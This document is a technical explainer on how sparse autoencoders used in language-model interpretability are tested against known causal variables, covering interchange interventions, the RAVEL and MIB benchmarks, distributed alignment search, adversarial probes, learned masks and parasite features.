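# Testing whether sparse autoencoder features isolate known causal variables

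## Sparse autoencoders, causal variables and interventions

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns, without labels, to express the internal states of a larger network as sums of a few directions from a large set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by their inner workings, apply sparse autoencoders to language models hoping that each direction stands for one thing the model represents, such as a country, a verb tense or a person's name. This is hard to check in general because nobody has a full list of what a language model represents, but researchers can check it in cases where they already know a quantity that the model uses.

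The country of a city is one such quantity. A competent language model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". A researcher can pick out the autoencoder's features for country, record their values while the model processes a sentence about Tokyo, and write those values into the model while it processes a sentence about Paris. The researcher then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still completes the second sentence with "French". *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset of such tests for cities, verbs and three other kinds of entity. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) later included RAVEL as one of eight measures for comparing sparse autoencoders.

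Here, a feature is any direction, group of directions or set of coordinates in an internal state. A feature detects country if an observer can tell from its activity which country the text concerns. A feature that detects country does not necessarily control it. It controls country if changing the feature changes the country in the model's answer. That change may also affect other things, such as the language, continent or time zone. The feature isolates country if changing it changes the country and nothing else.

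### Internal states and where to read them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The vectors (lists of numbers) it computes along the way are its internal states. The most important is the residual stream, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. In Llama 2 7B, the model used in the RAVEL experiments, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

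Attention heads and feed-forward blocks (MLPs) both add to the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLPs transform each token's vector separately. Because everything they add passes through the residual stream, Huang and colleagues treat it as a bottleneck and intervene there, at the last token of the entity's name. Other experiments intervene on the output of a single attention head. The site of a test is its combination of layer, token position and component, and a variable that is easy to find at one site may be absent from another.

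### The sparse autoencoder

A single coordinate of an internal state often responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis is that this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and the directions can overlap because only a few concepts are active at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) build on this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They assume that every state is a sum of a few unknown "ground truth" directions, and they train an autoencoder to find them.

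The encoder turns a state $h$ into a longer vector $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the state:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one latent, and $d_i$ is the direction that latent contributes. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or has a positive activation. Together the directions form the dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the state has numbers. Huang and colleagues used 16,384 latents for a state of 4,096 numbers. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

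Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared distance measures reconstruction error. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Designers usually hold each $d_i$ at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

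The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Take a single latent whose correct activation is 1, and set $\lambda = 1$. The loss is $(1 - z)^2 + z$, which is smallest at $z = 1/2$, so the trained latent reports half the true value even though a perfect reconstruction was available. Much of the later design work tries to keep the codes sparse without this bias. Seven designs recur in the tests that follow:

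- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the original design, given by the equations above.
- Gated: Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the decision to switch a latent on from the estimate of its size, and penalise only the decision.
- TopK: the encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations for each state and sets the rest to zero, which removes the need for a penalty. Gao and colleagues adapted this older idea to large language models.
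- BatchTopK: Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ states, so that some states may use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU: Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give every latent a learned threshold below which it stays at zero, and penalise the number of active latents instead of their sum.
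- Matryoshka: in the design of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), several nested dictionaries train together, and the first few latents must reconstruct the state without help from the rest.
- End-to-end: Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, train the autoencoder so that the model's output distribution stays the same when the reconstruction takes the place of the state.

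### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

Neither term of the loss measures whether the latents represent countries, or anything else a person might want to find. The designers would prefer to reward the autoencoder for recovering the model's true features, but they don't know what those are, so they reward accuracy and sparsity instead. Gao and colleagues point out that these substitutes can fail badly in the extreme case. An infinitely wide autoencoder that uses one latent at a time could act as a lookup table, with a separate latent for each state, and get an ideal score by reconstructing every state perfectly.

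Real dictionaries are nowhere near that limit, but milder versions of the problem remain. Braun and colleagues worry that an ordinary autoencoder may learn the structure of the dataset more than the structure of the network's computation. A direction can help reconstruct states because certain texts are common, whether or not any later layer uses it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point to mathematical results on unsupervised learning, which show that data alone cannot identify the true underlying variables without assuming some further structure. On their account, a trained autoencoder gives evidence of one sparse way to describe the states, but leaves open whether another dictionary would do as well.

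In small artificial networks, experimenters build in the features, so they can compare the directions a sparse autoencoder learns with the true ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) treats even a perfect geometric match as a correlational claim, because a latent's decoder direction may be correct while the encoder never activates the latent when the feature is present. Such a latent would be useless for changing the network's behaviour, and comparing directions would not reveal the problem.

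### Causal variables and interchange interventions

To test whether a feature controls a network's output, researchers need to predict what changing the feature should do. They do this by writing down a simple model of how the network might do the task. A causal variable is a quantity in that model whose change should alter the output predictably.

Addition is a good example because the variable never appears in the text. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, propose that a language model adds two-digit numbers using a "carry-the-one" variable. For 17 + 25 the variable is 1, since 7 and 5 make more than 9. For 30 + 47 it is 0. In this simple model of addition, setting the carry to 0 while computing 17 + 25 gives 32 instead of 42. The researcher then runs the network on 17 + 25 while setting the candidate feature to the value it takes on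 30 + 47. If the network also produces 32, that is some evidence that the feature acts as the carry variable. The benchmark repeats this test over many pairs of inputs.

This operation is an interchange intervention. Many papers call it activation patching, although that name also covers cruder edits, such as setting a state to zero or adding noise. Written for a feature $F$, a base input $x$ and a second input $x'$, the output after the intervention is

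$$\mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow F(x')}(x)$$

or, in words, what the network $\mathcal{M}$ produces on $x$ when $F$ has the value it would have on $x'$.

With a sparse autoencoder, $F$ is a set of latents, and the swap goes through the encoder and back. Let $h$ be the state for Paris and $h'$ the state for Tokyo. The researcher encodes both, obtaining $z$ and $z'$, and makes a mixed code $\tilde z$ that takes its entries from $z'$ for the latents in $F$ and from $z$ for all others. Decoding $\tilde z$ gives a new state, but an imperfect one, since the autoencoder never reconstructs $h$ exactly. Adding back the part it missed, $h - \hat h$, gives

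$$h_{\text{new}} = \hat h(\tilde z) + (h - \hat h) = h + \sum_{i \in F} (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i$$

Every latent outside $F$ cancels, and the state moves only along the chosen directions. Cunningham and colleagues edited states this way in their experiments. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, that without the correction the measured effect combines the effect of the swap with the damage from reconstruction. Methods that only rotate the state into new coordinates avoid this problem, because a rotation can be undone exactly. The main one is distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation from labelled examples.

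Huang and colleagues prefer interchange interventions to arbitrary edits because most arbitrary edits would put the network into states that no input produces. An interchange intervention swaps in a value that occurs naturally on another input, although the Tokyo value of one feature may still never occur together with the Paris values of all the others.

A full-vector patch, which swaps the whole state at the site, shows why control is too weak a standard. If the site holds everything the model has gathered about the city, the patch will change the city's country from France to Japan, but it will also change its language from French to Japanese. Leaving the state alone preserves the language but doesn't change the country. Huang and colleagues therefore use separate scores for changing the target attribute (cause) and preserving the others (isolation).

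### From detecting to controlling to isolating

Researchers usually describe a latent by what it detects. They look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or rank latents by how closely their activations follow some behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that such a ranking can be a poor guide to which latents control that behaviour. In one example, Google's Gemma 2 9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero hardly changed that probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, although the edit to the model's state was only a quarter as large. Guo, Li and Chen chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often the mismatch occurs. Better evidence comes from a wider test, in which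 they switched off single latents across four pairings of a model with an autoencoder and kept the cases with some effect. A linear probe, a simple predictor fitted to the activations, got the direction of the effect right in 17 to 35 per cent of these cases, compared with 91 to 97 per cent for a prediction from the model's own gradients.

Their explanation is geometric. Natural prompts produce states that differ from one another only along certain directions. Call the space of those directions $V$, and let $F(h)$ now stand for the model's output as a function of the state. Choose a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and any one natural state $h_1$, and define a second function

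$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta^\top (h - h_1)$$

The added term is zero on every natural state, so the two functions agree on all the data, and every correlation or probe score is the same for both. If an edit moves the state by $\bar u$ on average, its average effects under the two functions differ by $\zeta^\top \bar u$. When $\bar u$ lies outside $V$, a suitable $\zeta$ makes this difference arbitrarily large in either direction, so observational data alone cannot determine the effect of such an edit.

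How much this matters depends on how far real edits fall outside the observed space. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, they fell almost entirely outside it, but each group of comparable prompts contained at most eleven, which can span no more than ten of the thousands of dimensions. A larger sample would cover more. In any case, a researcher with access to the network can avoid the problem by running the intervention and observing its effect.

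A latent can control a concept without isolating it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and used them to examine autoencoders on two small language models. Most latents responded to only one concept. When the researchers forced the best latent for each concept to a high value, the target concept changed as intended, but so did several unrelated ones. They measured these changes with probes on the model's last layer, not in the text it wrote, so the side effects in its output could be larger or smaller. Even so, the result shows that a latent's selective response doesn't establish that changing it will have a selective effect.

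### What a known variable adds, and what it leaves open

A known variable fixes the test's right answer before anyone looks at the dictionary. It also allows a fair comparison, because a supervised method can search the same site for the same variable, and its score shows roughly what is attainable there. Without that comparison, a failure is ambiguous, as the opening question illustrates. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods they tried had difficulty separating country from language in Llama 2 7B, including one trained specifically to change the country without changing the language. If the network ties the two together, perhaps by working out the language from the country, no dictionary could legitimately pass that part of the test, and "French" would be the wrong answer to expect.

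A successful swap is also limited evidence. A swap that produces "Japan" shows that the chosen latents can determine the country in the answer. It does not prove that the network uses the same pathway without the edit, because an edit can also work by activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

The largest gap concerns the features that nobody has labelled. RAVEL lists six attributes for cities, while the larger autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues trained have about 65,000 latents, and a test on the six covers only the latents selected for them. The six are also not a random sample, since people already had words for them, and the network's categories may be different. Gao and colleagues checked their own dictionaries against 61 labelled questions and acknowledged that the measure rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A good result on countries is therefore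 weak evidence about the other latents. A poor result gives some reason to doubt them, since countries are common in text and the model is known to use them. Sparse autoencoders could still be useful for exploration, because a supervised method needs a named variable to begin, while a dictionary may suggest variables that nobody had thought to name.

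## Choosing a variable and checking that the model uses it

A sparse autoencoder can fail a test on a known variable because its dictionary is poor. It can also fail because the network has no such variable, or holds it somewhere other than where the researcher looked. Ruling out these other explanations takes some work before anyone opens the dictionary:

1. Write down a causal model of the task: its variables, how each depends on the input, and how the output depends on them.
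2. Make pairs of inputs on which the chosen variable takes different values.
3. For each pair, work out from the causal model what the network should output on the base input once the variable has its value from the second input.
4. Discard inputs that the network answers wrongly without any intervention.
5. Swap the whole state at several sites, and keep a site where this changes the output.

For cities, the causal model is little more than a lookup table in which the city's name fixes each attribute separately. In RAVEL, the expected answer is therefore the second city's value when the prompt asks about the attribute under test, and the original answer otherwise. The second input does not have to ask a question, because any sentence that mentions Tokyo makes the network build a state for Tokyo. Huang and colleagues take some of these inputs from Wikipedia. They exclude facts that the network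 gets wrong because they want to explain how it succeeds, and because different methods might handle its errors differently.

Some tasks allow a more direct way of finding the expected output. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied how the small language model GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". To judge an edit that should replace Mary with another name, they write the same sentence with the other name in it, run the model on that sentence, and patch the resulting state into the original run. The edit is correct if it leads to the same next word as this patch. This standard is fairer at a site that only partly controls the answer, because the edit only has to do what the genuine state would do there. But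 the method needs a prompt that differs in only one attribute, which isn't possible for cities because no real city is in Japan and otherwise identical to Paris.

### Sites that hold several attributes

A test of isolation needs a site where patching the full vector changes the language and the continent along with the country. If a site held only the country, swapping its whole state would change the country and leave the language alone, so the crudest possible edit would get a perfect isolation score. Makelov and colleagues therefore require attributes to be entangled at a site before anyone credits a dictionary with disentangling them. Their task meets this condition, since many sites in GPT-2 Small carry both the repeated name and the order of the two names.

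The choice of layer also affects the result. In Llama 2 7B, country features from the early layers failed on cities that were not in the training data. From layer 8 onwards, the best supervised method in Huang and colleagues' comparison could change the country fairly reliably, but its isolation score was only 0.5 at layer 8 and rose to 0.8 by layer 16. A researcher who tested a dictionary only at layer 8 might blame it for failing to separate country from other attributes, when even the supervised method could not separate them there.

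The right output is harder to determine when one attribute entails another, as a country entails its continent but not the reverse. As with country and language, the right answer depends on the network. If the network looks up both attributes from the city's name, setting the country to Japan should leave Paris in Europe, but if it works out the continent from the country, the same edit should move Paris to Asia. RAVEL's labelling rule assumes separate lookups. Using Paris and Madrid would avoid the conflict, but both are in Europe, so that pair can't show whether a country feature also changes the continent. The reverse edit is easier to judge because setting the continent to Asia should leave the country as France under either causal model, even though the combination is odd.

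Huang and colleagues deliberately included attributes that are related in different ways. Time zone helps predict country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are less closely correlated but share the same set of possible answers. Huang and colleagues accept that for some pairs there may be no feature that scores perfectly on both cause and isolation, and they would treat this as a finding about how the network organises its knowledge.

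### How the pairs decide which variable is tested

A test on multiple-choice questions can easily target the wrong variable. In one task from MIB, the benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, the prompt states that a box is brown and lists four colours lettered A to D, and the network has to give the letter of the right one. A plausible causal model has two variables, the position of the right answer in the list and the letter beside it. In this model, the network finds the position, looks up the letter and outputs it.

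Take a base input in which "brown" comes last, so that the correct output is D. The expected output after a swap depends on the second input:

| Second input | If the feature holds the position | If the feature holds the letter | If the feature has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown" second, letters A to D | B | B | D |
| "brown" last, letters P to S | D | S | D |
| "brown" second, letters P to S | B | Q | D |

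Each pair has to change both the position and the letters so that a position feature, a letter feature and a feature that does nothing each give a different answer. If only the position changes, a letter feature looks like a position feature, and if only the letters change, a position feature looks like one that does nothing. Supervised methods also learn from these pairs, so a badly chosen set can make both the test and the supervised reference unreliable.

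A low score for a full-vector patch doesn't mean that the site is inactive. In a late layer, where the network has already turned the position into a letter, patching the whole state for the pair in the table's last row should produce Q. That counts as a failure for the position variable even though the patch has changed the output. Researchers therefore need to look at which wrong answers the patch gives.

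### The carry in two-digit addition

A causal model can be correct as arithmetic and still be a poor description of the network. The carry-the-one variable is the clearest case so far. Let the two numbers have tens digits $t_1, t_2$ and ones digits $o_1, o_2$. MIB's causal model computes a carry $c$, which is 1 if $o_1 + o_2 > 9$ and 0 otherwise, and then the answer:

$$10\,(t_1 + t_2 + c) + \big((o_1 + o_2) \bmod 10\big)$$

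With 17 + 25 as the base input and 30 + 47 as the second, setting $c$ to 0 changes the answer from 42 to 32. This is a good pair because the likely mistakes all give different answers. An edit with no effect leaves 42, one that copies the whole sum gives 77, and one that copies the last digit together with the carry gives 37. If the second input were 10 + 22, copying the whole sum would also give 32, so that mistake would look the same as a correct edit.

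*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmark's results for two language models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each score below is the percentage of pairs on which the edited network gives the expected answer, at the method's best layer. DAS stands for distributed alignment search. The masks are learned choices of which coordinates, principal components (the directions along which the states vary most) or autoencoder latents to swap.

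| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 35 | 65 |
| Mask on the state's own coordinates | 43 | 58 |
| Mask on principal components | 44 | 56 |
| Mask on sparse autoencoder latents | 44 | 55 |
| Full-vector patch | 35 | 45 |

The carry has only two values, so an edit that set it at random and left the rest of the sum alone would be right 50% of the time. No method does better than that on Gemma 2. On Llama 3.1, DAS is 15 percentage points above 50% and the autoencoder is five points above it.

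The result on Gemma 2 can't be blamed on the autoencoder, since the supervised methods found nothing either, even though they had the labels. The ten-point gap on Llama 3.1 is harder to interpret. It may reflect a weakness of the dictionary, but the supervised method is wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so it has hardly established that there is a carry variable to find. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of these sums right, so an inability to add doesn't explain the errors.

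Later attempts have not improved the results much. One team in the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe added a nonlinear step to DAS, which raised the best score for a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 64 to 79 per cent but left the score for the carry at 65. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test on four-digit sums. The paired sums differ in the carry into the tens or hundreds column, but match in the preceding digit of the answer and in the carry out of that column, so a correct swap changes exactly one digit of the answer. A variant of DAS produced the exact expected answer on only 1.6 per cent of new problems in one version of the model and 12.5 per cent in another.

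Even so, failure by every method doesn't prove that the networks have no carry variable. The two-digit tests intervened at the last token of the input, and the carry may sit elsewhere, or in a form that a swap at one site can't capture. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives some support for this, since its experiments suggest that language models compute the digits of a sum largely independently. The researchers changed the units digit in a way that called for a carry, checked whether the tens digit also rose by one, and concluded that mechanisms outside the circuits for individual digits probably handle carries.

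### The objection that people impose the variables

Every test of this kind starts from a person's idea of how the task works. The network may divide the task up differently, and then a dictionary that perfectly recovered the network's variables would still score badly. Makelov and colleagues raise this concern about earlier evaluations built on human concepts. They also call it a central limitation of their own evaluation, because the attributes they choose determine the states they compare each edit against.

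They took their attributes from an earlier study of how GPT-2 Small performs this task, rather than picking ones that seemed natural. They also tried other sets of attributes, which worked no better. One of these, a more flexible set, ended up approximating the features they already had. More generally, they make the comparison only if the supervised dictionary passes its own tests. If labelled examples yield features that control the answer in the expected way, the chosen variables are probably close to something the network uses.

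Another way to meet the objection is to start from the network's behaviour. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) first fitted a simpler surrogate model to find the cues that seemed to drive the networks' answers, then used DAS to test whether those cues were present in the internal states and affected the output. The variables then depend less on textbook methods, although people still choose the form of the surrogate.

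How much supervised success proves depends on how flexible the supervised method is. Arad and colleagues warn that highly flexible nonlinear methods can find almost any variable, including ones that the network doesn't have. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear methods can do this too. A swap along one learned direction has the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \big(r^\top (h' - h)\big)\, w$$

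where $r$ reads the variable's value and $w$ writes it. When the method learns a rotation, as DAS does, $r$ and $w$ are the same unit vector. A general invertible linear map allows them to differ as long as $r^\top w = 1$. Now let $p$ be a unit direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and let $q$, at right angles to $p$, be a unit direction that raises or lowers the answer by ten. Choosing $r = p$ and $w = p + kq$ satisfies the condition for any $k$. The swap then moves the state along $q$ by $k$ times the difference between the two inputs along $p$. With a suitable $k$, the answer changes by ten when the carry differs, even if the network itself never passes information from $p$ to $q$. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. A rotation has less room for this. If the inputs don't already differ along $q$, it can shift the state along $q$ by at most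 half their difference along $p$.

They found such a feature in Llama 3.1 8B. Their map departs from a rotation in only two dimensions, yet it moved the carry where rotations had failed. Deleting those two dimensions from the state lowered the network's accuracy at addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1. The small drop is not conclusive because, as they acknowledge, networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. But the same kind of map could also make the carry direction change the answer by amounts other than ten. In Pythia 1B, it made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. No competent model of English should contain that variable, so a high score with this method is not enough to confirm the carry.

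A version of the proof also covers rotations, under stricter conditions, so DAS is not exempt. A supervised score is better evidence when the same method fails on nonsensical variables and when removing the learned subspace harms the task. Another check is where the unedited states lie. For genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B, states from singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the states separated along one direction, but the output changed along another. If a supervised reference relies on a parasite feature, its score is not a fair target for a sparse autoencoder, because a dictionary can describe the network correctly without combining the two directions.

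## Building the supervised reference: alignment search, probes and masks

Huang and colleagues used three kinds of supervised reference in RAVEL. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for a subspace to swap. An adversarial probe is used to find a subspace whose removal hides the variable, and a learned binary mask selects which of the state's own coordinates to swap.

### Two variables on rotated axes

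Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduce DAS with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

$$h_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ$$

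and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The natural causal model has one variable for $p$ and one for $q$, but neither neuron holds either of them, because the variables lie along axes turned 20° away from the neurons.

The base input has $p=0$, $q=1$, and the second input has $p=1$, $q=1$. Setting $p$ to its value from the second input should change the answer from false to true. The middle columns below give the values of $p$ and $q$ that each edited state encodes.

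| What the edit swaps | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $p$ | $q$ | $h_1+h_2-1.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 | −1.20 (false) |
| First neuron | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 | −0.26 (false) |
| Second neuron | −0.34 | 1.28 | 0.12 | 1.32 | −0.86 (false) |
| Position along the axis of $p$ | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 (true) |

Swapping either neuron disturbs both variables and leaves the answer false, while swapping along the rotated axis changes only $p$ and gives the right answer. Swapping the whole state would also work for this pair, since both inputs have $q=1$. If the second input had $q=0$, the whole-state swap would give "false", while the swap along the axis would still give "true".

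The neuron's failure is easy to miss because swapping the first neuron gives the expected answer for 15 of the 16 combinations of a base and a second input. The pair in the table is the only exception. Most expected answers are "false", and the threshold hides moderate errors in $p$ and $q$.

### Distributed alignment search

DAS looks for the right axes when nobody knows the angle:

1. The researcher chooses a site and a number of dimensions, $k$.
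2. An orthogonal matrix, which at first is arbitrary, rotates the states of both inputs into new coordinates.
3. The first $k$ coordinates of the base state take their values from the second state, and the inverse rotation turns the result back into an ordinary state.
4. The rest of the network runs on the edited state.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the causal model's expected answer more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.

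If the rows of $W$ are the $k$ axes, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W^\top W\,(h' - h)$$

and the loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the expected answer $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}} = -\log P(y \mid h_{\text{new}})$$

In the two-neuron network, $k$ is 1 and the right $W$ is $(\cos 20^\circ, \sin 20^\circ)$. The method needs pairs of inputs with expected answers, but no labels for the states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a learned basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that the causal model doesn't cover.

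On Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues learned only the $k$ axes, because learning a full rotation of 4,096 coordinates takes a lot of compute. They tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 axes, and 512 or 2,048 worked best for most attributes. The supervised reference for an attribute is therefore often a large subspace rather than a single direction. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation, which removes the need to try several values of $k$.

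Plain DAS has no reason to spare the other attributes. A swap of the whole state would satisfy its loss whenever that swap changes the country correctly. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced, adds a second kind of training example. A swap that changes "France" to "Japan" must also leave "French" in place when the prompt asks for the language. For a target attribute $A$ and a set $O$ of other attributes, the loss is

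$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{B \in O} \mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}}(B)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}}(B)$ is the cross-entropy between the edited network's answer about $B$ and the original answer. This version needs labels for every attribute that the feature should leave alone. It helped most with continent and time zone, which plain DAS tended to change whichever city attribute it was trained on.

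### The adversarial probe

An ordinary linear probe finds directions that predict the country, but the state may hold the same information along other directions as well. The adversarial probe in RAVEL tries to find all of them. It deletes a subspace $W$ from the state, leaving $f = (I - W^\top W)h$, and trains a linear classifier $\theta$ on what remains:

$$\min_\theta \max_W \; \mathrm{CE}(\theta^\top f, A)$$

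Here CE is the classifier's cross-entropy error in predicting the attribute $A$. Training adjusts the classifier to lower this error and $W$ to raise it. If the classifier can do no better than guess by the end, the deleted subspace contained all the information a linear classifier could use to predict the country. The researcher then swaps that subspace between inputs, as in DAS.

The labels are easier to produce, since each state needs only the name of its country. But training never runs the network on an edited state, so it doesn't favour directions that affect the output over directions that merely correlate with the country.

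Classifiers also have trouble with attributes with many values. Each of the 986 verbs in RAVEL has its own past tense, so when a probe is trained on half of them, the correct labels for the rest are missing from its training data. Ordinary linear probes on layer 7 of Llama 2 scored 0 per cent on the past tense of new verbs, but 100 per cent on verbs from the training set in new sentences. For new cities they scored 96 per cent on continent, 78 on country and 18 on latitude. DAS can in principle handle a value that was missing from its training data, because it copies the value from another state and doesn't need a label for it.

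### The learned binary mask

The mask keeps the original neurons as its coordinates and learns which ones to swap. Each coordinate $i$ has a trainable number $m_i$, which determines how much of the second state to use:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_i/T}}, \qquad h_{\text{new},i} = (1 - s_i)\,h_i + s_i\,h'_i$$

Gradient descent can't learn an on/off choice directly, so training starts with soft choices and hardens them by lowering the temperature $T$. With $m_i = 0.01$, $s_i$ is 0.73 at $T = 0.01$ and more than 0.9999 at $T = 0.001$. Huang and colleagues lowered $T$ from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$. They used the same loss as for DAS, plus a penalty to keep the mask small. They also trained a multi-task version with the isolation loss, which generally did better without the penalty because the isolation loss already discourages unnecessary swaps.

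A mask cannot rotate the axes. In the two-neuron network, it can swap neither neuron, either one, or both, and none of these choices isolates $p$. A mask on principal components or autoencoder latents can do better if those coordinates align more closely with the variables.

### Finding the site at lower cost

All these methods need a site, and finding one with DAS is slow because each layer needs its own training runs. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) shortens the search by choosing the layer before training any rotation. It uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch.

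Chang and colleagues' largest test uses MIB's multiple-choice questions and looks for two variables, the position and the letter of the right answer. For each variable, they record how the causal model's answers change when they swap that variable across many pairs of inputs. They also swap the whole state at each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and record how the network's output changes. They then use optimal transport to pair variables with layers whose swaps have similar effects, using a version that can leave irrelevant layers unmatched. After trying the most promising layers on separate data, they run DAS only at the best one for each variable.

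| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 510 minutes |
| DAS at the layers chosen by optimal transport | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 25 minutes |
| Mask on principal components | 77.0% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 15 minutes |

These are averages over five runs. The search that uses less compute scores about four points lower than full DAS on position and almost the same on the letter. Chang and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to add four-bit binary numbers, and both versions of DAS scored 99.1 per cent on its carries. DAS can evidently find a carry variable in a network that has a clear one, which makes its poor results on the carry in language models more informative.

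A researcher who has an autoencoder at only one layer doesn't need this search, because the reference has to come from that layer. The saving matters when a researcher is choosing which layer's autoencoder to test, or where to train a new one.

### What a supervised score establishes

When multi-task DAS scores well on new cities, it has found a linear subspace at the site that can be swapped to change the country in the answer without changing the other tested attributes. A dictionary could match that score if the directions of some of its latents spanned the subspace and the remaining latents and the reconstruction error contributed nothing within it. Swapping those latents would then change the state exactly as DAS does. Spanning a 512-dimensional subspace would take at least 512 latents, although a smaller group might match the score if most of those dimensions hardly affect the output.

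The reference score is not an upper limit, because training can miss a good solution. In the table above, a mask on principal components beats DAS by seven points on the letter, even though DAS could in principle have learned the same axes. A dictionary that outperforms the reference is therefore not necessarily suspicious.

A subspace can also succeed without being the simplest description of what the network stores. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "taxi" entails "car". But a second rotation split this subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. An autoencoder with separate latents for the words might look worse than DAS in a search for a single entailment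 variable, while describing the network more accurately.

### Whether the comparison is fair

DAS has an advantage over the autoencoder because it trains on the same kind of intervention that the test uses, while the autoencoder trains only to reconstruct states. In RAVEL, more supervision generally brought higher scores, as Huang and colleagues expected. A gap between the two methods therefore reflects both the quality of the dictionary and the value of the labels. DAS also has more freedom to fit the task. With 512 axes it adjusts about two million parameters, whereas selecting from 16,384 latents involves only one on/off choice per latent. Testing on new cities limits the benefit of memorising examples, but DAS can still tailor its directions to the variable.

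The autoencoders in RAVEL had some supervision. Huang and colleagues trained them on Wikipedia sentences that mentioned the entities in the training set, and used labels to select latents for each attribute. But the edit did not add back the reconstruction error, which put the autoencoder at a disadvantage whether or not it had separated the attributes.

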